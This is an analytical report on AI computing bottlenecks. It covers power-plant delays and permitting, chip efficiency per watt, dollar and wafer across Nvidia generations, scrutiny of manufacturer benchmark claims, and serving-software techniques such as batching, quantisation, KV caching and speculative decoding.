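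Paying more helps a single buyer more than it helps buyers as a whole. Turbines now have a resale market, and one buyer there paid 16% above the original price for an earlier delivery slot, or 46% with all costs included. That was probably a bargain, given what a lost quarter costs. But the deal only changed who received the turbine and when, just as Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 changed who used the chips. Higher prices increase the total supply only when manufacturers respond by expanding, as the engine makers are doing.

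Some developers can't make the bid at all. Lenders want a developer to have a customer before they finance a power plant, and customers want a credible opening date. The developer can't offer that date until it has paid deposits on the equipment, and it needs the loan to pay them. A company like OpenAI or Microsoft can solve this problem by committing early, but a small developer often can't.

Comparing growth rates can make the problem look worse than it is. *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) reports that data centres' power demand is growing 19% a year and the grid 2%, but the grid is about 20 times as large. At those rates, starting from the Berkeley laboratory's figures for 2024, demand from data centres would rise by 36 terawatt-hours in the first year and supply by 82. Data centres' demand would begin to grow by more than supply each year around 2029, even if nobody else used more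 electricity.

If demand keeps compounding, paying more to get power sooner cannot meet it indefinitely. *AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026) starts from a projection that American AI data centres will grow from 5 gigawatts in 2025 to 50 in 2030. Another tenfold increase by 2035 would require more electricity than the whole country buys today. That is an extrapolation, and chips or money might run out first, but it does mean that the argument for buying power sooner applies to this decade.

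### Permits are not for sale

Air-pollution rules make it hard to build a very large gas plant quickly. In most of the US, a simple gas plant that could emit more than 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year needs a major review, which can add years. Even with good pollution controls, a plant of about 259 megawatts reaches that threshold if it runs all year. A gas plant powering a gigawatt campus therefore has to limit its running hours, use cleaner equipment or go through the review.

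Permit and pipeline problems have delayed the power supply for Project Jupiter in New Mexico, where Oracle plans 1.3 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI. In November 2025 its developer applied for permits for two gas plants and promised to run one of them below capacity, to keep its emissions 1.1 tons under the limit. State officials considered such a narrow margin unenforceable. The developer lowered both emissions caps, but after 7,155 public comments and a decision to hold a hearing, it withdrew the applications and switched to fuel cells. New Mexico's Supreme Court then suspended the permit process in August 2026, and the gas pipeline missed its completion date that month. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in spring 2027 and the full supply in mid-2028.

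At Huang's rate, delaying 1.3 gigawatts by a quarter costs $13 billion, but the developer could not pay to make the court move faster.

Other states are much more welcoming. A proposed 560-megawatt fuel-cell plant in Texas got its standard permit in 26 days for $900. Musk's company put the power plant for its Memphis data centre across the state line in Mississippi, which let the turbines run for up to a year without an air permit. A refusal can stop a project, but as long as enough states keep approving projects, it's more likely to move the industry's growth elsewhere than to end it.

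### The chip that waits

A delay reduces the income from chips as well as postponing it, because better chips become available in the meantime. If AI chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, a chip that sits idle for its first year should then rent for about 23% less than it would have at the start.

In Epoch AI's cost model, the 1-gigawatt site costs $13 billion a year if its computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. Nearly all of that cost continues while the equipment sits idle, so a three-month delay wastes about $3 billion in the first case and under $2 billion in the second.

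This makes paying for fast power even more worthwhile. It also means that an owner whose chips arrive before the electricity never recovers all the lost computing. The financial loss was smaller than usual in 2026 because scarcity raised rents for old chips as well as new ones, but owners can't count on that happening again.

A developer that learns of the delay early enough can avoid most of this loss by ordering better chips later. Unplanned delays cause the greatest losses. Oracle gave formal notice in September, after regulators blocked a pipeline permit for a New Mexico data centre that is almost certainly Project Jupiter. According to 刘亚南, Oracle will postpone its payments if the site is not running on schedule in 2028, which leaves the developer with much of the cost of waiting.

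## What better hardware saves: power, money or silicon

Chips improve every year, but an improvement offsets a shortage only if it saves the input that is short. Output per watt matters where electricity is scarce, and output per wafer matters where chip production is limited. Output per dollar shows how much computing a budget can buy, though money has not been the main limit on the largest developers. A new chip can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

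### Per watt, per dollar and per wafer

Suppose a designer replaces a one-die processor chip with a two-die chip and runs both dies at half speed, so total output stays the same. Slower circuits can work at a lower voltage, and the energy of each operation falls roughly with the square of the voltage, so a 29% cut in voltage halves the chip's power. The new chip therefore does twice as much work per watt, but output per wafer is halved because each chip uses two dies.

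| | Old chip | New chip |
|---|---|---|
| Output (units) | 1 | 1 |
| Power | 1 kilowatt | 0.5 kilowatts |
| Processor dies | 1 | 2 |
| Total output from 100 megawatts, with plenty of dies | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Total output from 100,000 dies, with plenty of power | 100,000 | 50,000 |

Where power is short, the new chip doubles output. Where wafers are short, it halves output and leaves three-quarters of the 100 megawatts unused.

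The gains from real chips are less extreme but just as uneven. The B200 and B300 each have two processor dies. Each die is about as large as the H100's single die and is made with the same family of manufacturing processes. The next table compares their 8-bit arithmetic with the H100's, using the power figures given earlier and prices from Epoch AI.

| Gain over the H100 in 8-bit arithmetic | B200 | B300 |
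|---|---|---|
| Per watt of IT power | 1.76 times | 1.66 times |
| Per dollar of chip price | 1.76 times | about 1.55 times |
| Per processor die | 1.26 times | 1.26 times |
| Per gigabyte of HBM | 1.12 times | 0.70 times |

A developer short of power gains a lot from either chip, but one short of processor dies gains much less. The B300 does 30% less arithmetic per gigabyte of memory than the H100, though its extra memory is still useful, as the tests on coding agents below show. Epoch AI's own per-dollar figure for the B300 is higher, at 2.33, because it also includes the chip's faster 4-bit arithmetic.

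Gains per dollar can also come from a lower profit margin, which saves no electricity or silicon. In Epoch AI's data, Amazon's Trainium2 delivers 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB200. But Epoch AI prices Trainium2 at what Amazon pays its manufacturing partners, and the GB200 at what Nvidia charges its customers. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* quotes a statement in which Amazon advertises an advantage of only about 30% over comparable GPUs.

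### Where the gains come from

Smaller transistors save electricity and silicon, because each one uses less energy to switch and more of them fit on a wafer. But they are no longer the main source of progress. From the H100 to the B200, 8-bit arithmetic per watt of rated chip power rose 47% with almost no change in transistor size. From Blackwell to Rubin, which moved to the 3-nanometre process, it rose 83%, according to SemiAnalysis figures reproduced in gu-log's *NVIDIA's Compute Magic* (2026). Smaller transistors probably explain part of the larger jump, but 3-nanometre wafers are harder to get.

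Lower-precision numbers save power, silicon and memory. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256, and a 4-bit number 16. Shorter numbers need smaller multiplier circuits, and Epoch AI notes that, as a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles a chip's throughput. It also halves the memory a model takes up. A model with 400 billion parameters needs 800 gigabytes at 16 bits, 400 at 8 and 200 at 4.

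Using fewer bits per number increases rounding error. Apart from the sign, a common 4-bit format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so a 5 has to become a 4 or a 6, an error of 20%. Engineers limit the error by giving each small block of numbers its own scaling factor and by keeping the most sensitive parts of a model at 8 or 16 bits. Many errors also cancel out when the chip adds up thousands of products. Training is more sensitive to rounding than inference, because it accumulates many tiny adjustments that coarse rounding can erase. How much accuracy a model loses at 4 bits depends on the model and the method, so a fair comparison of a 4-bit chip with an 8-bit one has to measure accuracy as well as speed.

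Specialised arithmetic units brought the largest single jump. An ordinary processor uses much of its energy to fetch instructions and move data. A matrix unit carries out a whole block of multiplications with one instruction and passes the results straight from one multiplier to the next. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* reports that Google's first TPU had 29 times the throughput of an ordinary processor on neural networks and 80 times the energy efficiency. Every leading AI chip now has such units, so nobody can repeat that jump by adding them.

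Faster memory helps because chips often wait for data during inference. With only a few users, a chip performs one or two operations for each byte it reads, although it could perform two or three hundred, according to the investment firm Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*. *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) models inference speed using four hardware quantities: memory bandwidth, memory capacity, arithmetic speed and the time chips lose waiting for one another.

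Linking more chips closely reduces some of these waits. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many separate blocks of parameters, called experts. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* describes the company's move from linked groups of eight chips to racks of 72. In the larger group, each chip has to hold only a few experts and can apply them to many users' tokens each time it reads them from memory. This increases each die's output, although the rack needs extra switches.

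Better cooling reduces a site's power use without changing the chips. Nvidia's liquid-cooled Rubin systems can use water at 45 °C, so they need no chillers, according to Energy Magazine (2026). But a site that already has a PUE of 1.1 could run only 10% more computing equipment on the same power, even with perfect cooling. Gains from better power delivery are similarly limited, because designers can remove each wasteful voltage conversion only once.

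### Three generations compared

The table compares Nvidia's last three generations. Memory and speed for the H100 and B200 come from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. The B300's speed is derived from GamesBeat's *Nvidia Blackwell Ultra sets reasoning records in MLPerf debut*, which reports that the chip does 4-bit arithmetic 1.5 times as fast as the B200. Rubin's memory and speed come from Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026), and its power from a benchmark run that NVIDIA (2026) published in November.

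| Chip | HBM (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | System power per chip (watts) | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | 8-bit arithmetic per rated watt (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 | 3.35 | 1,453 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 1.00 |
| B200 | 180 | 8.0 | 2,090 | 9,000 at 4 bits | 1.47 |
| B300 | 288 | 8.0 | 2,216 | 13,500 at 4 bits | 1.26 |
| Rubin | 288 | 19.2 | about 3,150 | 50,000 at 4 bits, sparse | about 2.7 |

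"Sparse" means the figure assumes the chip can skip many multiplications by zero, so Rubin's peak speed is not directly comparable with the others. Peak speed can also stay the same while a chip gets worse in other ways. Nexithon Technologies reports that Nvidia lowered Rubin's stated bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 terabytes per second without an announcement. The links between chips also became 17% slower, but the advertised arithmetic speed did not change.

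An older Epoch AI estimate found that arithmetic per watt grew 28% a year from 2010 to 2024. Epoch AI's current overview gives both "roughly 40%" a year and a doubling time of 2.7 years, which are inconsistent because doubling in 2.7 years means growing about 29% a year. The 40% figure dates back at least to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which compared chips at 16 bits. From the H100 to Rubin, 8-bit arithmetic per rated watt rose about 2.7-fold in roughly four years, or 28% a year. A little under 30% a year therefore looks like the better estimate for Nvidia's chips, which would mean that the older trend has continued.

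Performance per dollar has improved faster. Epoch AI divides the peak performance of all AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them. From 2023 to 2025, this ratio grew 49% a year, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. That rate comes from a trend line, but growth was uneven. The ratio was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40% a year. The data end just before memory prices rose sharply in 2026, so this year's gain may well be smaller.

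If performance per dollar grows faster than performance per watt, each dollar of chips needs more power. Epoch AI's overview reports that watts per dollar have stayed roughly flat. But a B300 costs about 1.6 times as much as an H100 and has twice the power rating, so its rated power per dollar is roughly 20% higher. A company that spends the same amount on chips as before may therefore need a larger grid connection.

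### A test with real coding agents

A chip's peak speed is a poor guide to how well it runs AI agents, which send long and repetitive requests. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), published in August, presents a benchmark for this kind of work. SemiAnalysis recorded 393 sessions in which its staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It replaced the content to protect privacy but kept the timing and the pattern of repetition. The benchmark replays these sessions on different chips, with varying numbers of users at once, and divides the output by the full cost of owning and running the hardware. In the runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request was 88,000 tokens long and the median reply was 413.

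On Qwen3.5, a Chinese model with 397 billion parameters, a B300 at 4-bit precision gave 12 times the performance per dollar of an H100. Assuming the cost of ownership rises in proportion to the chip's price, one B300 did the work of about 19 H100s. The B300's peak speed at 4 bits is only 6.8 times the H100's at 8 bits, and it reads numbers from memory only 4.8 times as fast.

Memory capacity probably accounts for much of the difference. Each request from an agent repeats nearly all of the conversation so far, and a chip that has kept its earlier results in memory (the KV cache) does not have to recompute them. A server that runs out of room has to fetch old results from slower memory or recompute them. An eight-chip H100 server has 640 gigabytes of HBM. At 8 bits the model takes up 397, which leaves 243 for the users' conversations. Eight B300s have 2,304 gigabytes and need about 200 for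 the same model at 4 bits, which leaves almost nine times as much room for conversations.

A comparison of the B200 and the B300 on DeepSeek V4 Pro shows this effect more directly. The B300 server had room for 43 million tokens of past conversation, and the B200 server had room for 22 million. With 384 sessions at once, the B300s found 91% of what they needed in HBM, while the B200s found only 73% with about half as many. But the B300 costs more, and its performance per dollar was similar to the B200's except at the highest loads.

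Measured against each scarce input, the factor of 12 becomes roughly 13 times the output per watt, 10 times per processor die and 5 times per gigabyte of HBM. Customers who rent chips gain less than owners. This autumn, renting a B300 for an hour cost three to four times as much as renting an H100, so a renter would have got five or six times as much output for the same money.

The figure of 12 is a single result for one model, and other results in the benchmark are less favorable to new hardware. With few simultaneous users, the H200, an H100 with more memory, nearly matched the B200 per dollar on DeepSeek V4 Pro. On another model, MiniMax M3, ordinary eight-chip Blackwell servers beat the more expensive 72-chip racks. Quilici and colleagues say that Nvidia and the developers of a widely used serving program have put little effort into running the large Kimi K3 model on H100-generation chips,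 so the results can understate what old chips can do. The sessions also come from the staff of one research firm using one programming tool. Still, AgentX is much easier to trust than a manufacturer's own figures, because SemiAnalysis has published the data and says it checks the accuracy of every result.

### What manufacturers claim

Estimates of Blackwell's advantage over Hopper, the H100's generation, range from about 2.5 to 65 times. The lowest is the ratio of peak 8-bit speeds. *MLPerf v5.1 AI Inference Benchmark Showdown* (Mujtaba) reports that the B300 produced 4.7 to 5.2 times as many tokens per chip on MLPerf, the standard industry benchmark. *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* (Mujtaba) reports a 20-times advantage on a newer benchmark for agents. According to a summary on SemiWiki, Blackwell racks produced 9.7 to 65 times as many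 tokens per dollar in an earlier SemiAnalysis test, which *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) described in February.

That last range mostly reflects differences in how quickly each user gets an answer. When slow answers are acceptable, a chip can serve many users at once, and old chips do this fairly well. If every user needs fast replies, an old chip can serve only a few at once, and its total output falls sharply. A manufacturer can therefore choose the response speed at which its new chip looks best, and a gain advertised as "up to" some figure usually reflects such a choice.

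Some headline figures may combine different quantities. IT-Online repeats Nvidia's claim that its GB300 racks deliver up to 50 times the throughput per megawatt of Hopper. TechBriefly's *Nvidia reports 50x throughput gain for Blackwell Ultra in agentic AI push* (2026) explains the 50 as the product of two gains, ten times the speed for each user and five times the tokens per megawatt. If that is right, a megawatt yields five times as many tokens, because the tenfold gain in speed does not add to the total.

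The claims for Rubin range even more widely. It does 1.83 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per watt as Blackwell. Nvidia reports over 10 times the throughput per kilowatt on the MLPerf Endpoints test, and Elmeleegy (2026), writing for Nvidia in *More Performance From Every Byte*, gives up to 30 times the agent throughput per dollar. In June, Energy Magazine expected up to 100 times the performance per watt.

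The details behind the factor of 10 show how much depends on the set-up:

| | Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 32 | 48 |
| Simultaneous requests | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens per second | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 100.9 | 60 |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 410 | 37 |

Each Rubin chip handled 32 requests at a time, compared with one for each GB300 chip. Per chip, Rubin produced 28 times as many tokens, with the same amount of memory and 2.4 times the bandwidth. New hardware alone can hardly explain that, so the GB300 set-up was probably far from optimal. The power figures may not be comparable either, since 60 kilowatts is 1,250 watts per GB300 chip, below the chip's 1,400-watt rating. The organisation that runs the benchmark had verified the GB300 result but not yet Rubin's.

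Comparisons can also mislead when the chips were tested at different times. Nvidia raised the GB300's throughput on one MLPerf test 2.7-fold in six months through software alone, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*. Anyone who compares a new chip running current software with an old chip's original score counts software gains as hardware progress.

Nvidia's rivals make similar claims. AMD says its new MI455X produces up to 30% more tokens than Rubin on one MLPerf test, and up to 30% more per dollar (Hart, 2026, *AMD MI455X Beats Nvidia on LLM Tokens per Dollar*). But the MI455X has 432 gigabytes of HBM, 50% more than Rubin. Even if AMD's figure is correct, the chip produces about 13% fewer tokens than Rubin per gigabyte of HBM, the component that is hardest to get.

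### What could slow the gains

Cuts in numerical precision are close to their limit. Common formats have gone from 32 bits to 16, 8 and then 4. Only two more halvings are possible even in theory, and a 1-bit number can take just two values. Epoch AI sees little or no room below 4 bits. Without further cuts, designers have to rely on the slower gains at a fixed precision. Rahman found in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that chip speed for 16-bit arithmetic has risen 36% a year. Part of that gain came from chips that use more silicon and power, so the gain per wafer or per watt is smaller.

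Memory improves more slowly than arithmetic. Memory capacity and bandwidth have doubled about every four years, while arithmetic speed has doubled every 2.3 years, according to an older Epoch AI report reposted by ALLPCB. From the A100 to Rubin, peak low-precision speed rose at least 56-fold and bandwidth 11-fold, by Wing VC's count, though the recent cut to Rubin's bandwidth lowers the latter to about 10-fold. The delay before data starts to arrive from memory has not improved at all, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*. The small memory cells on the processor die have also barely shrunk in the latest manufacturing processes, so they take up a growing share of each die. Designers can add more HBM instead, but HBM is scarce.

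New chips also take time to raise the average efficiency of installed chips. Blackwell chips were first sold in late 2024, and a year later the GB200 and GB300 made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming*. If capacity grows 2.6-fold a year and each year's chips do 29% more computation per watt, the average installed chip trails the newest by about nine months in efficiency but still improves 29% a year. If sales growth slowed sharply, the average would fall further behind.

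Owners can speed this up by replacing old chips, but the case for doing so depends on what is scarce. A site with 100 megawatts of IT power can run about 69,000 H100s. Replacing them with 47,800 B200s raises the site's capacity to 121,000 H100e. If the old chips are scrapped, each B200 adds a net 1.1 H100e to the world's total, compared with 2.5 at a new site. Replacement makes sense for an owner who cannot get more power, but the old chips are worth keeping when wafers and memory are short and power is available elsewhere.

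## How software gets more output from the same chips

Improving the serving software, which runs a finished model for its users, can raise the output of installed chips without a new fab or grid connection. It saves electricity, processor dies and memory because the same chips produce more tokens. The savings depend on which part of the chip was idle before.

### Reading a prompt and writing a reply

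A language model handles each request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it reads the prompt. The chip processes thousands of tokens in parallel, so it uses each parameter it fetches from memory thousands of times, and arithmetic speed usually limits how fast prefill runs. In the second, called decoding, the model writes the reply one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The chip has to fetch the parameters again for every token, so memory bandwidth is usually the limit.

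*Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives figures for a small model with 7 billion parameters on an A100. The chip has to read all 14 gigabytes of parameters for each token. At 2,039 gigabytes a second, this takes about 7 milliseconds, so a single user gets at most 145 tokens a second. The chip can do the roughly 14 billion operations needed for each token in 0.045 milliseconds, so its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

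Decoding also has to read a record of the conversation so far, called the key-value cache, or KV cache. In each layer, the model computes a key and a value for each token. The key determines how much weight the token gets when the model processes later tokens, and the value holds the information passed on to them. The serving software keeps the keys and values in HBM so that the chip does not have to recompute them at every step. Prefill fills the cache, and each decoding step reads all of it and adds one entry.

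A simple rule estimates how long either phase takes:

time = the larger of (operations ÷ arithmetic speed) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

The rule takes the larger of the two times rather than their sum because a chip can calculate one layer while it loads the next. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the rule to show that bandwidth limits more of decoding on the H100 than on the A100, because arithmetic speed rose more than bandwidth did. *SLIM* (2026) supports the rule with measurements. As it gave a small model more work, throughput levelled off while the chip was using about 80% of its memory bandwidth on average, with peaks near 100%.

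### A trillion-parameter model on one rack

In May 2026 Epoch AI applied this rule to Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model has 1 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token, according to its model card, *Kimi K2.6*. It runs on a GB200 rack with 72 chips. The rack can perform 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, or half as many 8-bit operations, and can read 576 terabytes of data a second. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000. Epoch AI's rounded intermediate figures do not all agree, but its inputs are enough to redo the calculation.

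Decoding has to move two kinds of data:

- parameters: 1 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 500 gigabytes, which takes 0.868 milliseconds per step, or 868 milliseconds for 1,000 tokens
- KV cache: 35 kilobytes per token × 8,500 tokens on average ≈ 300 megabytes per user, which takes about 0.5 milliseconds for 1,000 tokens

All users share the 868 milliseconds spent reading the parameters, because one reading serves everyone. Each user has a separate cache, so the time spent reading caches grows with the number of users.

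The arithmetic also grows with the number of users:

- prefill: 8,000 tokens × 64 billion operations ÷ 720 quadrillion ≈ 0.7 milliseconds, plus about 0.2 for attention (the calculations with keys and values), or roughly 1 millisecond per user
- decoding: about 0.1 milliseconds for the parameters and 0.2 for attention, or 0.3 per user

Prefill adds another 0.9 milliseconds for reading the parameters once. If calculation and data movement overlap perfectly, the time to serve a batch of B users, in milliseconds, is:

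time = the larger of 1.3 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B

The two are equal at 869 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 1,090 users. Below that number, an extra user adds little time, so total output rises. Above it, arithmetic holds output at about 770,000 tokens a second (1,000 tokens ÷ 1.3 milliseconds).

Epoch AI puts the crossover near 870 users. Its final formula uses 0.5 milliseconds for decoding arithmetic, although its derivation gives 0.3. The formula implies a maximum of 670,000 tokens a second, while the article elsewhere gives 610,000 and 640,000. These discrepancies are small compared with the difference in performance between an ideal rack and a real one.

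### From the ideal rack to a real one

To close that gap, Epoch AI fitted three corrections to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same basic design. The best fit has chips reaching 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak bandwidth, and losing 5 milliseconds per step to communication and other delays. In the example, this changes the times to:

- arithmetic: 1.3 ÷ 0.65 = 2 milliseconds per user
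- data movement: 869 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 2,900 milliseconds, plus 0.5 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 1.7 per user
- delays: 5 × 1,000 = 5,000 milliseconds

With 10,000 users, arithmetic takes 20 seconds and data movement takes slightly less. With the 5 seconds of delays added, producing 10 million tokens takes 25 seconds. That is 400,000 tokens a second, which matches Epoch AI's calibrated figure. Each user receives 40 tokens a second, just above the 35 that Epoch AI treats as the minimum acceptable speed.

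The table shows the same calculation for smaller batches. The last column assumes that the rack is always full and that each chip rents for $9.52 an hour, the late-November price of a B200.

| Simultaneous users | Ideal output (tokens per second) | Calibrated output (tokens per second) | Calibrated speed for each user (tokens per second) | Rent per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 109,000 | 12,400 | 124 | $15.40 |
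| 1,000 | 730,000 | 105,000 | 105 | $1.80 |
| 5,000 | 770,000 | 308,000 | 62 | $0.62 |
| 10,000 | 770,000 | 400,000 | 40 | $0.48 |

The corrections raise the crossover, the number of simultaneous users a rack needs to reach its maximum output, from about 1,090 for an ideal rack to about 8,700 for a real one.

The figure of 400,000 tokens a second may be somewhat optimistic. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) uses a similar model but assumes 40% arithmetic efficiency, based partly on measurements of 34% to 48% for attention during prefill. At 40%, the rack would produce about 250,000 tokens a second at the minimum speed. The tests Epoch AI used for calibration also ran on systems much smaller than a full rack.

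A rough check suggests that the calibrated estimate is about the right size. NVIDIA reported in September 2025 that a GB200 rack produced 4,024 tokens a second per chip on DeepSeek-R1, another large Chinese model, when replies had no deadline. That is about 290,000 tokens a second for the whole rack, though the test used different prompts and software that is now more than a year old.

### Sharing one reading among many users

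Serving many users in one batch is the most important technique, because the chips can read the parameters from memory once for the whole batch instead of once per user. Larger batches stop helping when the chips' arithmetic speed becomes the limit, when replies become too slow, or when the users' caches fill the memory. The GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes of HBM. Once the parameters are loaded, the remaining memory can hold about 41,000 conversations of 9,000 tokens, but only about 2,900 of 129,000 tokens.

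Mixture-of-experts models depend on large batches even more than other models do. Kimi K2.6 uses only 3.2% of its parameters for each token, which cuts the arithmetic on parameters 31-fold. But each token uses 8 of the 384 experts in a layer, and different tokens use different ones. If the choices were random, 100 users would together use about 88% of the experts, so the chips would have to read nearly all the parameters at every step. An ordinary model with 32 billion parameters and the same attention design would reach its ideal crossover with 35 users. Mixture-of-experts models therefore suit providers with enough traffic to fill large batches.

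Spreading the experts over more chips, as Nvidia's 72-chip racks do, can greatly increase output. Patel and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, which has 256 experts in a layer. An eight-chip server has to keep 32 of them on each chip, while a group of 64 chips keeps 4 on each. If the number of users per chip stays the same, each expert in the larger group handles eight times as many tokens every time its weights are read from memory. At 60 tokens a second per user, each chip in a 72-chip GB200 rack produced almost three times as many tokens as a B200 in an eight-chip server. At 130 tokens a second per user, the advantage disappeared because the batches were small enough to fit on eight chips.

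Compressing the KV cache saves bandwidth and memory capacity. Kimi K2.6 uses multi-head latent attention, which stores a compressed summary of each token's keys and values. Without compression, its 64 attention heads (parallel attention calculations) and 61 layers would need about 1 megabyte per token instead of 35 kilobytes. Reading the cache would then take nearly 15 milliseconds per user for 1,000 tokens, and the ideal rack could produce at most about 68,000 tokens a second, one-eleventh as many as with compression. Compression requires roughly four times as much attention arithmetic during decoding, but the higher output easily justifies it here. *LaMoSys3.5D* (2025) describes grouped-query attention, an older method with a similar purpose, in which several heads share the same keys and values.

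Developers usually choose the experts and the attention method before they train a model, so these savings come with new models rather than software updates to existing ones.

Quantisation, which stores a model in fewer bits per number, can be applied after training. Nvidia's *Kimi K2.6 NVFP4* (2026) is a version of the model already converted to the company's own 4-bit format. Reading the parameters takes 0.87 milliseconds per step at 4 bits, but would take 3.5 at 16 bits. With 100 users on the ideal rack, using 4 bits instead of 16 raises output almost fourfold. With thousands of users, reading the parameters matters less, and most of the gain comes from faster arithmetic. Using 4-bit instead of 8-bit arithmetic for the parameters then multiplies ideal output by about 1.6.

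Patel and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 scored very slightly higher on school mathematics problems at 8-bit precision than at 4-bit. But they consider the test too easy to reveal much, so running at 4 bits could reduce accuracy more on hard tasks.

### Putting idle hardware to work

Prefill leaves the memory links mostly idle and decoding leaves the arithmetic units mostly idle, so chunked prefill runs the two together. The software cuts a new prompt into pieces and processes one piece alongside each decoding step for the users already being served. In the ideal example with 1,000 users, overlapping the phases cuts the total time from 2,369 to 1,369 milliseconds, which raises output 1.7-fold. The gain can never exceed twofold, and with 10,000 users it is only 1.2-fold because arithmetic is then the limit most of the time. Attention calculations overlap less well than the rest, which reduces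 the gain on long prompts.

Speculative decoding uses idle computing capacity to reduce the number of decoding steps. A small draft model, or an extra part of the main model, proposes the next few tokens. The main model checks them all in one pass and keeps those that match its own predictions, so reading the parameters once can yield several tokens. Patel and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy on DeepSeek-R1.

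According to Epoch AI, good implementations triple decoding speed at a given batch size, but overall output rises by a factor of only 1.6 to 2 because prefill does not get faster. The ideal example gives similar factors of about 1.9 with 500 users and 1.6 with 1,000, assuming prefill and decoding run one after the other.

Chunked prefill and speculative decoding both use the same idle arithmetic capacity, so their gains do not multiply. With 1,000 users and chunked prefill already in use, the ideal rack has almost no capacity left for checking drafts. A real rack benefits more from speculative decoding because taking fewer steps also means fewer 5-millisecond delays. If the model checks four drafted tokens for every three it keeps, calibrated output rises about 2.5-fold with 1,000 users, but only 8% with 10,000. Mixture-of-experts models can gain less because the drafted tokens may need different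 experts, so more weights must be read from memory.

Large operators often run prefill and decoding on separate machines because long prompts interrupt other users' replies when both phases share a chip, and because each phase works best with a different arrangement of chips. Separation gives up the overlap that chunked prefill provides, but Patel and colleagues found that it still raised output per chip at almost every reply speed on Nvidia hardware. On AMD's MI355X it helped only with large batches and slow replies, probably because the software was less mature.

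Separating prefill from decoding also lets an operator adjust the ratio of chips to suit the workload. For requests with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, the best configurations for high total output used up to four groups of prefill chips for each decoding group. When users wanted fast replies, the best configurations used three or four decoding groups for each prefill group. However, separation requires sending the KV cache across the network. For DeepSeek-R1, an 8,192-token prompt produces about 500 megabytes of cache, which takes 5 to 10 milliseconds to send over one chip's network link at full speed.

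### Long prompts, and prompts the chip has seen before

Long prompts reduce output much more than in proportion to their length. Each token in a prompt draws on all the earlier ones, so the attention arithmetic grows with the square of the length. On the ideal rack, prefill takes about 0.9 milliseconds for an 8,000-token prompt. A 128,000-token prompt is 16 times as long but takes about 64 times the work, or 57 milliseconds, of which attention accounts for 46. In Epoch AI's calibrated estimates, output falls by about 70% when prompts grow from 8,000 to 25,000 tokens, and by about 97% when they grow to 128,000.

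Those estimates treat each request as new, but coding agents resend most of their input with each request. In the 393 sessions that Quilici and colleagues used for their benchmark, the median request had 142,000 tokens and the median reply had 444. More than 95% of the input repeated earlier requests, so a server that keeps the KV cache from those requests can skip most of the prefill.

Suppose 95% of a 128,000-token prompt is already in the cache. The chip then processes only 6,400 new tokens, and the time spent on arithmetic for the whole request falls from about 60 milliseconds to 8. In the ideal case, output rises more than sevenfold. On a real rack the gain is closer to three- or fourfold, because reading the long cache during decoding becomes the limit. Epoch AI's long-prompt figures therefore probably understate by a factor of about three how many coding agents a rack can serve.

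A cached prompt takes up memory even while the user is away. NVIDIA (2026) describes HBM as the most contested kind of memory in a data centre, with idle conversations and duplicate copies of a model taking up the same space. Software can move idle caches to the server's ordinary memory. In one test of AMD's software, reloading 32,000 tokens from ordinary memory took 0.32 seconds, compared with about 2.5 seconds to recompute them. Ordinary memory has become expensive too, but it is still easier to add to a server than HBM.

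Reuse can also fail without any obvious error. In one AMD test, the software found matching prompts but discarded most of them because it had deleted a small piece of data needed to resume. After a fix, the share of the prompt it reused rose from 5.6% to 96%. A benchmark that measured only speed would have missed another failure, in which the software copied cached data to the wrong places. The model found only 2 of 128 facts hidden in long prompts before the repair and all 128 after it.

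### The price of a fast reply

Users get faster replies when fewer people share the chips, but each token costs more. In the calibrated table, increasing each user's speed from 40 to 105 tokens a second raises the rent per token almost fourfold. Increasing it further to 124 raises the rent another eightfold, because fixed delays and reading the parameters already take up nearly all the time.

Measured costs follow the same pattern. Patel and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 on B200s costs about $0.56 per million output tokens at 50 tokens a second and around $4 at 125, or about seven times the cost for 2.5 times the speed. Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6, introduced in early 2026, offered about 2.5 times the speed for 6 to 12 times the price. The models and hardware differ, so the similarity is rough, but it shows that a company can sell faster replies without faster chips.

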